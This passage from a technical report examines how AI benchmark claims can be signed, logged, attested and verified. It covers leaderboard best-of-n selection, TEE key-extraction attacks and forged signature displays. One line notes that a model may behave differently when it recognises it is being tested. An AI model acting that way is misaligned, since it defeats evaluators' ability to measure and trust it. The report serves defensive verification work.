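Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010), in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, combined these defences in The Update Framework (TUF), which grew out of the updater for the Tor privacy network. TUF divides the work among four signed files, which can each have their own keys:

- The **root** file lists the keys that may sign the other files.
- The **targets** file lists the available software and its digests.
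- The **release** file, which TUF now calls the snapshot, lists the current version of the root and targets files. It prevents mix-and-match attacks.
- The **timestamp** file identifies the latest release file and expires soon, which limits freeze attacks.

The user's computer downloads the timestamp file first and follows the digests from there. Somebody has to sign a new timestamp file very often, so its key may have to be on an internet-connected server, where it is easier to steal. With that key alone, a thief can only carry out a freeze attack, which ends when one of the other files expires. To publish malicious software, the thief would also need the release and targets keys, or the root keys, which the owner can keep offline.

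An evaluator could similarly sign each record once and also publish a short-lived signed list of the records it still stands by. Cappos and colleagues recommended both kinds of signature for software, because a signed list alone gives users no convenient way to check a package they got elsewhere. In their trial, the second layer of signatures added 2–5% to the overhead.

The expiry date should be on the list of current records, which goes out of date, rather than on the score. A measurement from March does not become false after 30 days. Readers then have to download the list often. When Samuel and colleagues tried TUF on Python's package registry, which then had about 8,000 libraries, the release file was about 1.5 megabytes (460 kilobytes compressed) and changed whenever a developer published a new version.

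### Withdrawn claims

The reader's software can detect only some of the ways a true record goes out of date. If the developer updates the model's files, their digest changes and no longer matches the one in the old record. If the model is available only through an API, the reader can't check its files and has only the test date for judging whether the record is still current.

Finding wrong answers in HarborQA 2.1's answer key would not change any digest. Alder Lab would still have measured 83.4% on that version, but the score would no longer be good evidence of ability. The benchmark's owner may know about the fault before the lab does, so readers should check for notices from both.

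If the lab itself made the mistake, it has to withdraw the record. Samuel and colleagues distinguish *implicit revocation*, in which trust ends automatically, for instance on an expiry date, from *explicit revocation*, in which someone tells users to stop trusting a key. An attacker who can keep serving a user old data can hide an explicit revocation, so the record also needs an expiry date.

Alder Lab should withdraw the faulty record and keep its key, since revoking the key would cast doubt on all its other results. Software makers have lacked a good way to withdraw a signed package or revoke a key. In August 2008, an intruder at Red Hat got the company's systems to sign several malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for remote logins. Red Hat believed its custom hardware had protected the key, but it had no secure way to make its customers' computers reject the signed packages. Around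 the same time, an intruder broke into the server that signed packages for Fedora, another Linux distribution. Fedora replaced its key by sending out a package signed with the old key, which the intruder might have been able to use.

### Judging old signatures after a key theft

The date inside a record is only the signer's claim. Someone who steals Alder Lab's key in August can sign a false record and date it March.

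A *trusted timestamp* prevents this. The lab sends the digest of its signature σ to an independent timestamping service, which adds the current time t and signs both:

T = Sign(sk_TS, H(σ) ‖ t)

A trusted timestamp proves that a signature existed by time t, but not when the lab signed the claim or ran the test. If a thief obtained the signing key at time c, readers can keep trusting signatures with t < c and reject the rest. Sigstore's log gives each signature a timestamp for a similar purpose.

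The date c is hard to establish. Microsoft never found out how hackers got the key they used in 2023, and Nikon had no safe period to fall back on. If the owner picks a date that is too late, some forgeries will pass, and if it is too early, readers will reject genuine records. The cautious choice is the last date on which the owner can show that the key was safe.

A dishonest signer could also disown an embarrassing claim by falsely saying that its signing key was stolen. This excuse would be less convincing if the claim had been public under the signer's name for months and the signer had never objected.

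### How a transparency log works

A transparency log provides that public display. It usually stores its entries in a *Merkle tree*, a structure that combines many digests into one. Suppose a log has four entries:

- E₁, the developer's signature on Larkspur-8B
- E₂, another lab's score for the model
- E₃, Alder Lab's record from March
- E₄, Alder Lab's correction from June

The log builds the tree as follows:

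1. It hashes each entry, Lᵢ = H(0 ‖ Eᵢ).
2. It hashes the results in pairs, A = H(1 ‖ L₁ ‖ L₂) and B = H(1 ‖ L₃ ‖ L₄).
3. It hashes that pair to get the root, R₄ = H(1 ‖ A ‖ B).
4. It signs the root together with the number of entries and the time.

The 0 and 1 stop anyone from passing off a pair of digests as an entry. Changing any entry changes the root.

An *inclusion proof* shows that an entry is in the log. For E₃, the log sends the reader L₄ and A. The reader hashes E₃ to get L₃, combines L₃ with L₄ to get B, combines A with B, and compares the result with the signed root. The proof contains two digests for a log of four entries, three for eight entries, and about 20 for a million.

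A *consistency proof* shows that the log has only added entries since an earlier visit. Suppose the reader saved the root when the log had three entries, R₃ = H(1 ‖ A ‖ L₃). The log now sends A, L₃ and L₄. The reader uses the first two to recompute R₃ and all three to recompute R₄. If both match, the first three entries are unchanged. If the log's operator had altered the score in E₃, L₃ would be different, and nobody could find digests that produce both roots.

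These proofs do not prevent a replay. In July, a distributor can still show E₃ with a valid inclusion proof from March. To detect this, the reader has to get a recent root and look for later entries about the same model.

### Split views and witnesses

The operator of a log can also cheat by showing different versions of it to different people, which is called a *split view* or equivocation. For example, it could show auditors a log whose fourth entry is Alder Lab's correction and show one buyer a log with a different fourth entry. Both versions extend the same first three entries, so each passes its own consistency proof.

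The buyer and the auditors could expose it by comparing their signed roots, which would differ even though both were for a log of four entries. Few readers will do that, so some logs use *witnesses*, independent parties that follow the log, check each consistency proof and add their signatures to the root. A witness signs only one root for each size of log.

If readers require signatures from t of n witnesses, a split view can succeed only if at least 2t − n witnesses sign both versions. With five witnesses and four required signatures, at least three would have to cheat or fall under an attacker's control. With two required signatures, none would, because the operator could show each version to different witnesses. Readers should therefore require signatures from more than half of the witnesses.

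### What Certificate Transparency has caught

Certificate Transparency, the oldest large system of this kind, logs the certificates that identify websites. In September 2015, Google found a certificate for google.com in its logs that Thawte, a brand of the security company Symantec, had issued without permission. After further problems at Symantec, Google's Chrome browser no longer trusted certificates from the company's old system by late 2018.

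In September 2025, the internet company Cloudflare learned that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, had issued 12 certificates for Cloudflare's IP address 1.1.1.1 without permission since February 2024. The certificates were in public logs, but Cloudflare's monitoring had missed them.

An evaluator can watch a log for records under its name that it did not issue. A wrong score is harder to spot because someone has to regrade or rerun the test.

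### SCITT

The IETF has been working on a general version of such logs, called Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues) describes a service that accepts signed statements about any kind of product. The service checks the signature, applies its own published rules on what to accept, adds the statement to a log and returns a signed *receipt* containing an inclusion proof. Anyone can check the receipt offline. If the contents are confidential, the signer can register a digest instead.

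To correct a claim, the signer registers a new statement with the same subject, and readers can find both. Birkholz and colleagues don't specify how readers learn of changes, so a reader with an old receipt has to check for them. They also leave the revocation of stolen keys to others. If someone steals the log's own key, the operator may return the log to a point before the theft and issue new receipts from there. The order of entries in the log doesn't show when the signers signed them.

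Birkholz and colleagues allow a reader to check only the receipt and trust the service to have checked the signer's signature. For an important claim, checking both seems wiser, because a faulty log could issue a receipt for a statement that the named signer never made.

The architecture became a Proposed Standard, the first formal level of internet standard, in June 2026. According to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page in late November, the specification for communicating with the service was with the editors, the last stage before publication. The IETF's steering group was due to review one receipt format on 17 December, and another was at an early stage. The page also lists 39 related documents, many of them individual proposals, with no official standing, for recording what AI agents do.

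### The results that nobody publishes

Readers can use a log to detect altered or removed entries, but not results that were never registered. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that signers can register some statements and withhold others. They advise readers to reject statements without a registration receipt, which gives signers a reason to register the claims they want people to use but no reason to register embarrassing ones.

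AI developers may already publish results selectively, but readers cannot tell whether they do. Carro, Burnell and colleagues' *PREP-Eval* examined recent *system cards*, the reports that large developers publish with new models. The cards contained very little information about why the developers chose the benchmarks they reported, or whether they also ran others and left them out.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured one form of selective publication on Chatbot Arena, the LMArena leaderboard that later listed a special version of Llama 4. Developers could enter several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous names, see how voters scored each one, and publish only the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, the researchers identified 27 private versions from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Meta had 16 more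 on the separate image leaderboard, for a total of 43. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

### The best of n scores

Choosing the best of several scores raises the published result even if every version is equally good. Suppose each score is the model's true average μ plus random error with standard deviation σ, and the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution. The chance that all n scores fall below a given value is the chance for one score raised to the power n. The expected value of the best score is therefore:

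E[best of n] = μ + σmₙ, where mₙ = ∫ x · n · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ · φ(x) dx

Here φ is the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and Φ(x) is the area under it to the left of x. For HarborQA, with an average of 83.4% and a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, the formula gives:

| Runs | mₙ | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 83.4% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 84.1% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 84.8% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 85.2% |
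| 27 | 2.00 | 85.8% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 86.1% |

The first few runs help the most. After that, the gain grows very slowly and never exceeds σ√(2 ln n). A dishonest lab could gain 2.4 points from 27 runs without reporting a false number, and a difference that small would be hard to detect by repeating the test.

Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B on the real leaderboard. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

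They also simulated the effect with invented models, but reported the results inconsistently. Their summary gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20.

### The operator's reply

The leaderboard's operator, now called Arena, disputed much of the study. It said the simulated gains depended on a spread of scores that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said even this would disappear as new votes came in. It added that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. It also denied favouring large companies, saying that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as its capacity allowed.

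Arena is right that chance can explain the 17-point gap between the identical copies. Their margins were roughly ±21 points. If those are 95% intervals, the standard deviation of each score was about 11 points, and a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But a developer who picks the best score exploits the same chance variation. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical models would score about 22 points too high on average. Arena's figure of 11 points for 50 tests implies a standard deviation of about 5, which is plausible with more votes.

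When the versions differ in ability, new votes remove only part of the gain. If true ability varies across versions with standard deviation τ, and noise adds an error with standard deviation s, the winner's first score is on average mₙ√(τ² + s²) above the average version's. As votes accumulate, this advantage shrinks to mₙτ²/√(τ² + s²). The remainder lasts because voters really do prefer the winner, and it is zero for identical copies, where τ = 0.

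Arena considers this lasting part a benefit, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is reasonable for the developer, but a reader who compares the best of 27 attempts with a rival's only entry is partly comparing how many attempts each company had. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one this way.

Arena had also replied that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison objected that a company can choose which model to release after seeing all the scores, and the public never sees the others. Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score permanently and limiting the number of private versions, for example to three at a time. Arena instead promised that if a developer tests more than 10 versions in parallel, it will label the published score "provisional" until the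 released model has 2,000 new votes. Readers will learn from the label that the score may be noisy, but not how many versions the developer rejected.

### Registering a test before it runs

Medicine had a similar problem, because drug companies often withheld trials that showed a drug did not work. Most countries now require researchers to register a trial and its planned analysis in advance. Carro and colleagues propose the same for AI evaluations. The evaluator would record its goals, design and plan before the test, and later explain any departures from them.

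A transparency log can show that the plan came first. For Alder Lab, it would work like this:

1. The lab registers a plan with the digests of the model and the benchmark, the settings, the number of runs, the rule for calculating the final score, and a deadline for the result.
2. The log returns a receipt with the time of registration.
3. The lab runs the test.
4. It registers the result, whatever it is, with a reference to the plan.

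Anyone can see if the deadline passes without a result. Readers can also see if the lab registers 27 plans and reports only one score, and can use mₙ to estimate how much of that score might be luck. A September 2026 proposal on the IETF's list, for a SCITT format covering "pre-run evaluation criteria", is intended for this use.

The lab could get around the rule by registering digests of many secret plans and later revealing only the one that turned out well. The log should therefore show who registered each plan, which model family it concerns and how many plans are still open, even if the details stay secret.

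A developer could also run the test privately and register a plan only after seeing the result. No log can detect this if the developer has the model, the questions and the computers to run the test. To prevent it, someone else has to control something the test requires. A benchmark's owner could keep the questions secret and release a fresh set only in return for a receipt for the registered plan. A leaderboard is in a stronger position because every vote passes through its servers. Arena could register each private version on arrival, under a code name if necessary, and publish all the scores when the developer releases the model.

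## Hardware attestation and cryptographic proof of evaluation runs

A registered plan and a public log can show what Alder Lab promised to run and what it reported, but not that any computer produced the 834 correct answers. Two technologies offer evidence about the run itself. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a part of a computer that the hardware shields from the rest of the machine, and it can sign a report of the code it is running. A *zero-knowledge proof* is a mathematical proof that lets anyone check that a calculation gave a certain result without seeing the secret inputs.

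### How remote attestation works

Companies use trusted execution environments (TEEs) to process private data on computers they do not control. Intel's SGX shields a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP shield a whole virtual machine. In principle, even the computer's administrator cannot read or change what is inside.

*Remote attestation* lets someone elsewhere check what a TEE is running. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, describes how the chip maker vouches for the key that signs the report. For an evaluation, the process could work like this:

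1. The reader sends the TEE a fresh random number c, the *challenge*.
2. The hardware hashes the evaluation code as it loads. This digest, m, is the *measurement*.
3. The code runs the test and hashes the model, the benchmark and the score into one value, d.
4. The TEE signs a report, Sign(ak, m ‖ v ‖ c ‖ d), where v is the firmware version and ak is the *attestation key*.
5. The verifier traces the key's certificates back to the chip maker, compares m with the measurement of the published evaluation code, and checks that v is recent enough and c is the number the reader sent.

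The hardware attests only to the code. The reader believes the score because the published code requests a signature only after calculating a score, which someone has to confirm by reading the code. Instead of taking Alder Lab's word, the reader trusts the chip maker, the code and the secrecy of ak.

A public score has no single reader who could send a challenge to prove that the attestation report is fresh. The receipt for a registered test plan could serve as the challenge, because nobody could have known the receipt's contents before it was issued. A report that includes the receipt would therefore have to be newer than the plan.

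### Laminator

Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *LAMINATOR*, used this method to make the entries in a model card verifiable. The developer runs a Python script inside an SGX enclave, and the script measures one property of the model. For accuracy, the enclave signs:

Sign(ak, "AccAtt" ‖ H(M) ‖ H(D) ‖ a)

Here M is the model, D is the test dataset and a is the accuracy. Other scripts attest to how a developer trained a model, the make-up of its training data, or a single answer. The verifier keeps a list of which script may support which kind of claim, so a report from the training script cannot pass as a test result. Laminator also hashes each file as it reads it into memory, so the test uses the same copy that the report identifies.

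The prototype tested small models on census records, photographs of faces and film reviews. The largest had 14.7 million parameters, over 500 times fewer than an 8-billion-parameter language model. Hashing and signing added at most 0.35% to the time for an accuracy test, compared with running the same test in an enclave without them. This figure excludes any time added by the enclave itself.

Attesting to individual answers added more overhead. For the smallest model, it added about 30 milliseconds to a job that otherwise took less than one millisecond. The overhead fell to 0.9 milliseconds when the hardware attested once to an ordinary signing key and the program used that key to sign each answer.

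Duddu and colleagues point out that attestation guarantees which calculation took place, not that it was correct. A script with a mistake in its fairness formula would still get a valid report. They rely on outside certifiers to judge whether a dataset is a good test, and on chip makers to keep attestation keys secret.

### Attestable Audits

To protect both the developer's weights and the evaluator's questions, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose that both parties send their secrets to a TEE that neither can look inside:

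1. A newly started TEE creates a key pair and publishes an attestation that covers the public key.
2. The developer and the evaluator check the attestation. They then encrypt the model, the test code and the questions so that only this TEE can read them.
3. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, which keeps faulty or malicious code away from the rest of the system, and releases one combined result.
4. It signs the result together with the digests of the model, the test code and the dataset, and publishes the record in a transparency log.
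5. Later, another TEE serves the model to users. It loads the weights only if their digest matches the record, and signs each answer together with the digest, the user's prompt and the test result.

The last step would expose the kind of substitution that researchers found among shadow APIs.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarisation and toxic conversations. The enclave could not use a graphics processor (GPU), so they quantized the model to 4 bits to save memory.

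| | Enclave on a CPU | The same number of CPU cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 4-bit | 4-bit | 16-bit |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

In their summary, Schnabl and colleagues give the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure is for a CPU without an enclave. Based on the prices in their table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. If HarborQA's 1,000 answers averaged 500 tokens each, the run would take about three days and cost about $29 in the enclave, compared with 41 minutes and 60 cents on the GPU. The expense hardly matters for a model this small, but the delay might. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of around five times with GPUs that support TEEs, but at the time, several such GPUs could not be combined to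 run a larger model.

The design also lets a TEE certify that it made the 4-bit copy from the original weights, so a developer could test the copy and release the original. The result should be reported only for the copy, since accuracy differed by more than seven points between the enclave and the GPU, partly because of the difference in precision.

Schnabl and colleagues write that memory encryption keeps out attackers with physical access to the machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, disputes this for Nitro, which it says has no memory encryption and relies entirely on trust in Amazon. If that is right, the prototype protects the developer and the evaluator from each other but not from an Amazon employee with physical access to the machine.

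### Unlocking weights for approved software

In September 2026 the company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for developers who let customers run confidential models on their own computers. The weights stay encrypted until the customer's system shows that it meets conditions the developer has signed. In *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, Pogorelec (2026) describes how a key service sends a single-use challenge, verifies the hardware's report, and encrypts the model's key so that only the attested program can read it.

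An evaluator could use the same mechanism to confirm that a customer is running the tested model with the tested software. But an approved measurement only identifies the software. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique warns in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that if the approved program can export the weights, attestation will not remove that ability.

The public demonstration runs the key service and the customer's program in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence, a placeholder key and no protected hardware. All 91 checks in the test suite pass, but they also rely on made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. They show that the reference software follows its own rules. OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. Even on that hardware, as Pogorelec notes, a valid signature cannot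 be used to tell an authorised key from one that an attacker has extracted from the hardware.

### Attacks on the memory

Researchers have extracted such keys. Server TEEs encrypt data before sending it from the processor to the memory modules, but the encryption is deterministic. The ciphertext C = E(k, a, x) depends only on the key k, the memory address a and the data x, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker who can watch the connection between processor and memory can record the ciphertexts of known data and recognise them when they recur.

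Three attacks published in September and October 2025 used an *interposer*, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot:

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Makes several addresses lead to one memory location | Reads encrypted traffic | Reads encrypted traffic |
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer type |
| Platforms | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
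| Effect on attestation | Defeated, mainly by tampering with memory | Attestation key extracted | Intel attestation keys extracted |

Members of the Battering RAM team had also worked on BadRAM, an earlier attack that made two addresses share a memory location. The equipment for Battering RAM and WireTap costs $50 to $1,000, according to Keysight (2025). Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) write in *TEE.fail* that earlier work had put the price of such a setup at around $170,000. They built theirs for under $1,000 using second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron.

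Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from a fully updated Intel machine with Intel's highest trust status, which let them sign an attestation report for any code on any computer. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation check with a report from someone else's computer while running a language model without protection. On AMD's processors, they extracted an application's signing key from inside a protected virtual machine. AMD's attestation key seems to have been out of reach, since Sakurai lists only SGX and TDX as keeping their attestation keys in main memory.

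Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that the company's products are not meant to withstand physical attacks of this kind. AMD took the same position and planned no firmware update, according to the Ritual developer. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that physical access is exactly the threat these products are supposed to protect against.

Software cannot fix the flaw because the encryption is built into the processor. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers varied the encryption on every write, but it protected only a small amount of memory. Intel dropped this variation so that SGX on servers could protect up to a terabyte. In September 2026 Sakurai still considered it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix.

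### When the developer owns the machine

A developer that runs an audit on its own server can attach an interposer without having to get it past a data centre's guards and find the right machine, as an outsider would. It can open the case, take as long as it likes to extract the attestation key, and then sign any score for any model, with every report still tracing back to Intel. The developer could also read the evaluator's secret questions from the server's memory.

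The audited party should therefore not have physical control of the machine, but an ordinary attestation report does not show who does. The Ritual developer notes that anyone can run Google's published firmware on suitable hardware at home and get a report that looks just like one from a Google data centre.

Several projects add a signed statement about who holds the hardware. In Sakurai's design, an organisation signs the permanent ID number of each processor it looks after, and the verifier compares this number with the one in the chip maker's evidence. A key stolen from another machine does not help an attacker, because the chip maker's certificate ties that key to the other machine's number. In a prototype, the extra check took about five milliseconds. Intel's version, Platform Ownership Endorsements, covers only Intel's TEEs. The Proof of Cloud Alliance sends people to see the machines.

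Relying on these statements means trusting whoever signs them. A cloud company's signature is useful evidence if the developer cannot get into its data centre. The developer's own signature would only confirm that the audited party holds the machine.

Running the test on TEEs from several makers makes forgery harder but leaks more likely. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of breaking each of three systems, independently, and readers accept a score only if all three reports agree. The chance of a successful forgery is 0.05³, or about 0.01%. But the questions leak if any one system breaks, which has a 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, chance of happening. If the benchmark is public and the model is open, there is nothing to leak, so several systems are better than one.

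### Inputs outside the measurement

An intact TEE can still mislead if its program depends on something that the report does not cover. In 2025 Trail of Bits examined the system that Meta had built to summarise WhatsApp messages with AI inside TEEs. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 problems, eight of them serious:

| Problem | What an attacker could have done | Meta's fix |
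|---|---|---|
| The system loaded configuration settings after the hardware had taken the measurement | Load malicious code without changing the report | Strict limits on the permitted settings |
| The measurement left out tables that describe the computer's hardware | Invent a device with access to protected memory | A startup program that verifies the tables |
| The user's app believed the firmware's own statement of its version | Run old firmware with known flaws and claim it was current | Comparison with the version in AMD's certificate |
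| Reports contained no fresh value from the user's app | Break one TEE once, then reuse its report indefinitely | A random value from each connection in the report |

The attestation was also not tied to processors that Meta controlled, according to heise online's *Writing Help*, so an attacker could have used a compromised AMD processor from anywhere. Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 problems before launch and partly fixed four. It chose not to fix the other eight, which Trail of Bits had rated low severity or below.

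The Ritual developer reports that researchers used hardware tables to break into protected memory on AMD servers, in an attack called BadAML. The developer also reports that Google's cloud did not publish signed reference values for its hardware tables.

In an evaluation, an unmeasured settings file could raise the number of attempts per question or add a hint to the system prompt. The measurement would still match the published code, but the score would be wrong. The code should add a digest of every file and setting it reads to the signed data, as Laminator does for the model and dataset, and refuse any other input. Trail of Bits also recommends testing what happens when a component misbehaves or receives malicious input, which would have caught many of the problems in Meta's system.

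### Reports relayed from another machine

A fresh challenge from the user stops a dishonest service from replaying an old report, but the service could still forward the challenge to a genuine TEE elsewhere, return that TEE's report, and then answer the user's questions from an unprotected computer. To prevent this, developers try to tie the report to the encrypted connection, normally TLS.

In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) checked attestation protocols with formal analysis, which searches a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks. They found that an attacker could divert a user to a different server in both Intel's RA-TLS and a draft internet standard. Both protocols used attestation evidence in place of the certificate that normally identifies the server, so the user could tell that the right code was running but not whose machine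 it was running on.

In January 2026, Sardar and two other colleagues presented relay attacks on protocols that exchange the evidence during connection setup. According to Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs*, all current implementations of such protocols were vulnerable, including its own and Meta's. Sakurai adds that the attack is much harder against designs that tie the report to the server's certificate, because the attacker also needs a private key from inside the TEE. Trail of Bits recommends that the report cover a value derived from the whole connection setup. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes tying evidence to the current connection without changing the application, with a separate check to confirm the service's identity.

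A published score is less exposed to relaying than a live service. If the signed data contains the digests of the model and the test along with the result, the report is equally good evidence whoever forwards it. Relaying is a risk again when a reader combines reports. An evaluation that uses a CPU and a GPU needs evidence that both were in the same computer, and Chuang and colleagues got past that check with a borrowed NVIDIA report.

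### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof does not rely on a chip maker or on who holds the machine. The developer first publishes a commitment to its weights, C = H(w ‖ r), where w stands for the weights and r is a random value. It then proves that it knows some w and r for which:

C = H(w ‖ r) and Score(w, D) = 83.4%

The verifier needs only C, the dataset D, the score and the proof. If the system is sound, no one can feasibly produce a valid proof of a false statement. The proof reveals nothing else about the weights.

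The proof covers the calculation and the commitment, but not the later use of the model, so a developer could prove a score for one set of weights and serve another. To rule that out, the developer would have to prove that each answer came from the weights behind C. Whoever makes the proof also needs all the secret inputs, so a developer that proves its own score has to see the questions. Secure multiparty computation avoids this by letting two parties calculate a result without showing each other their data. But according to Duddu and colleagues, the parties have to be online together and repeat the work for each verifier.

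The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. The prover has to turn the whole test into a series of equations, and some of the functions in a neural network do not fit this form well. Duddu and colleagues cite a proof of training for logistic regression, a very simple model, on about 262,000 records with 1,024 attributes each. One pass through the data took 72 seconds, including the training itself. Schnabl and colleagues say that a 2024 system by South and colleagues, which proves that a model's outputs are genuine, is orders of magnitude slower than using a TEE. Duddu's and Schnabl's teams were both proposing TEEs as the alternative, and their comparisons are from 2024 and 2025, so newer proof systems may do considerably better. A small model that scores loan applications is a far easier case than a language model with billions of weights.

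Cheaper proofs would still need careful design. In many proof systems, the verifier tests the prover with random challenges. A published score has to convince people who were not there, so designers commonly use the *Fiat–Shamir transformation*, in which the prover calculates each challenge itself:

e = H(x ‖ a)

Here x is the full statement, including the program, the commitment, the dataset and the score, and a is everything the prover has sent so far. The usual security argument assumes that the challenge, which is the output of H, is as unpredictable as a random number. If the software leaves the score out of x, a dishonest prover may be able to see the challenge first and choose the score afterwards. Because H is a fixed public function, a prover that also writes the program can more easily design it around the challenges H will produce. The evaluator should therefore write the program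 and publish its digest in advance, and the verifier should reject proofs about any other program.

### Comparison with a trusted evaluator

The older alternative is to have a trusted third party run the evaluation. Duddu and colleagues object that a certifier such as Hugging Face can sign only what it can compute, and that some developers cannot share the data it would need.

| | TEE | Zero-knowledge proof | Trusted evaluator |
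|---|---|---|---|
| What the reader relies on | The chip maker, the code and whoever holds the machine | The proof system and the program | The evaluator's honesty and skill |
| Can the weights stay secret from the evaluator? | Yes | Yes | Only if the evaluator uses an API, which leaves the model's identity uncertain |
| Can the questions stay secret from the developer? | Yes | Not if the developer makes the proof | Only if the evaluator runs the model itself |
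| Extra cost | Small to large, depending on the hardware | Very high for large models in the 2024–25 comparisons | Staff time |
| Can it reveal a badly designed test? | No | No | Yes, if someone looks |

Alder Lab's faulty grading program shows why the last row matters. A TEE would have signed 83.4%, and a zero-knowledge proof would have confirmed it, because the program did produce that number. It took a person to notice that some of the accepted answers were wrong. People can also ask whether a model has seen the questions before or is behaving differently because it recognises that it is being tested.

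An evaluator cannot easily convince a stranger that it ran the test it described. For an important result, the evaluator would ideally design the test and study the answers, while a TEE in a data centre that neither the evaluator nor the developer controls would run the model and sign the score. Schnabl and colleagues' TEE releases only the combined result, so the evaluator would need the developer's agreement to see individual answers.

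## How people and software misread valid claims

After software verifies a record, it usually shows the result as a tick, a badge or a coloured bar. An attacker who cannot forge the signature may still be able to display a fake tick. Even a genuine tick can mislead people who take it to mean more than the signer claimed.

### Fake signature marks in email

Many email programs have supported signed messages since the late 1990s, through the OpenPGP and S/MIME standards. In *Johnny, you are fired!*, Müller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2019) tried to make 25 widely used programs display a false signature mark. They counted an attack as successful only if the message looked just like a genuinely signed one when the user opened it. They called a forgery *perfect* if it still looked genuine wherever the user clicked, and *partial* if the user could expose it by opening the signature details.

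| Standard | Programs tested | Perfect forgeries | Partial forgeries only | Total fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPGP | 20 | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| S/MIME | 22 | 7 | 8 | 15 |

None of the attacks broke the cryptography. Five OpenPGP programs and four S/MIME programs showed the mark for a valid signature in the message body, where the sender controls the text and pictures, so the researchers drew a copy of it.

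Two OpenPGP programs and three S/MIME programs showed only that somebody had signed the message, and never compared the signer with the sender. An attacker could sign with their own key and send the message under someone else's name. Other programs compared the two automatically, but the researchers got around this check in four of seven OpenPGP programs and all eight S/MIME programs. The programs that displayed the signer's name were safer because users could see who had signed.

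Signature wrapping worked on email too. A message can have several parts, and five OpenPGP programs could be made to check a hidden signed part while displaying an unsigned one. The researchers got Apple Mail to display "Johnny, You are fired!" as a message signed by Phil Zimmermann, the inventor of PGP, by using a signed note he had published in 2001. All but one of the S/MIME programs prevented this attack by requiring the signature to cover the whole message.

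Müller and colleagues reported the flaws to the programs' makers and recommended several changes:

- Show the result of the check outside the area that the sender controls.
- Always name the signer.
- Accept a signature only if it covers the whole message, even though this breaks signatures on forwarded messages and some mailing lists.
- Show the date of the signature, so that a reused old message looks suspicious.

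Web browsers increasingly show a warning when something is wrong and no mark when all is well. Müller and colleagues considered this unworkable for email because most messages are unsigned, so users would see warnings almost everywhere. Model hubs have the same problem, since very few models on Hugging Face have been signed with its signing feature. For now, hubs need to mark valid claims instead, and they should display the mark outside the model card so that a publisher cannot imitate it. They should show the signer's name and the type of claim beside the mark.

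### Signed PDFs that change after signing

Developers often publish system cards as PDFs, a format with built-in support for signatures. Software can edit a PDF by adding changes to the end of the file without altering the earlier part. A PDF signature covers two stretches of the file, one on each side of the gap that holds the signature. The file records these stretches as four numbers, which give the starting byte and length in bytes of the first stretch, then of the second.

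Mladenov, Mainka and colleagues (2019), in *1 Trillion Dollar Refund*, showed that anyone with one signed PDF, such as an Amazon invoice, could change what it displayed without invalidating the signature. They fooled 21 of 22 PDF viewers and six of eight online checking services, including DocuSign's. They used three kinds of attack:

| Weakness | Viewers affected | Online services affected |
|---|---|---|
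| The software could not find the information it needed to check the signature, but reported it as valid | 4 | 0 |
| The software did not notice content added after signing | 11 | 5 |
| The software checked the signed content in a new position and displayed other content in its place | 17 | 2 |

Adobe's main viewer had only the first weakness. It displayed altered text with a message that nobody had modified the document since signing.

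Mladenov and colleagues proposed that viewers check the four numbers before checking the signature:

a = 0, b > 0, c > b, d > 0, and c + d = the length of the file

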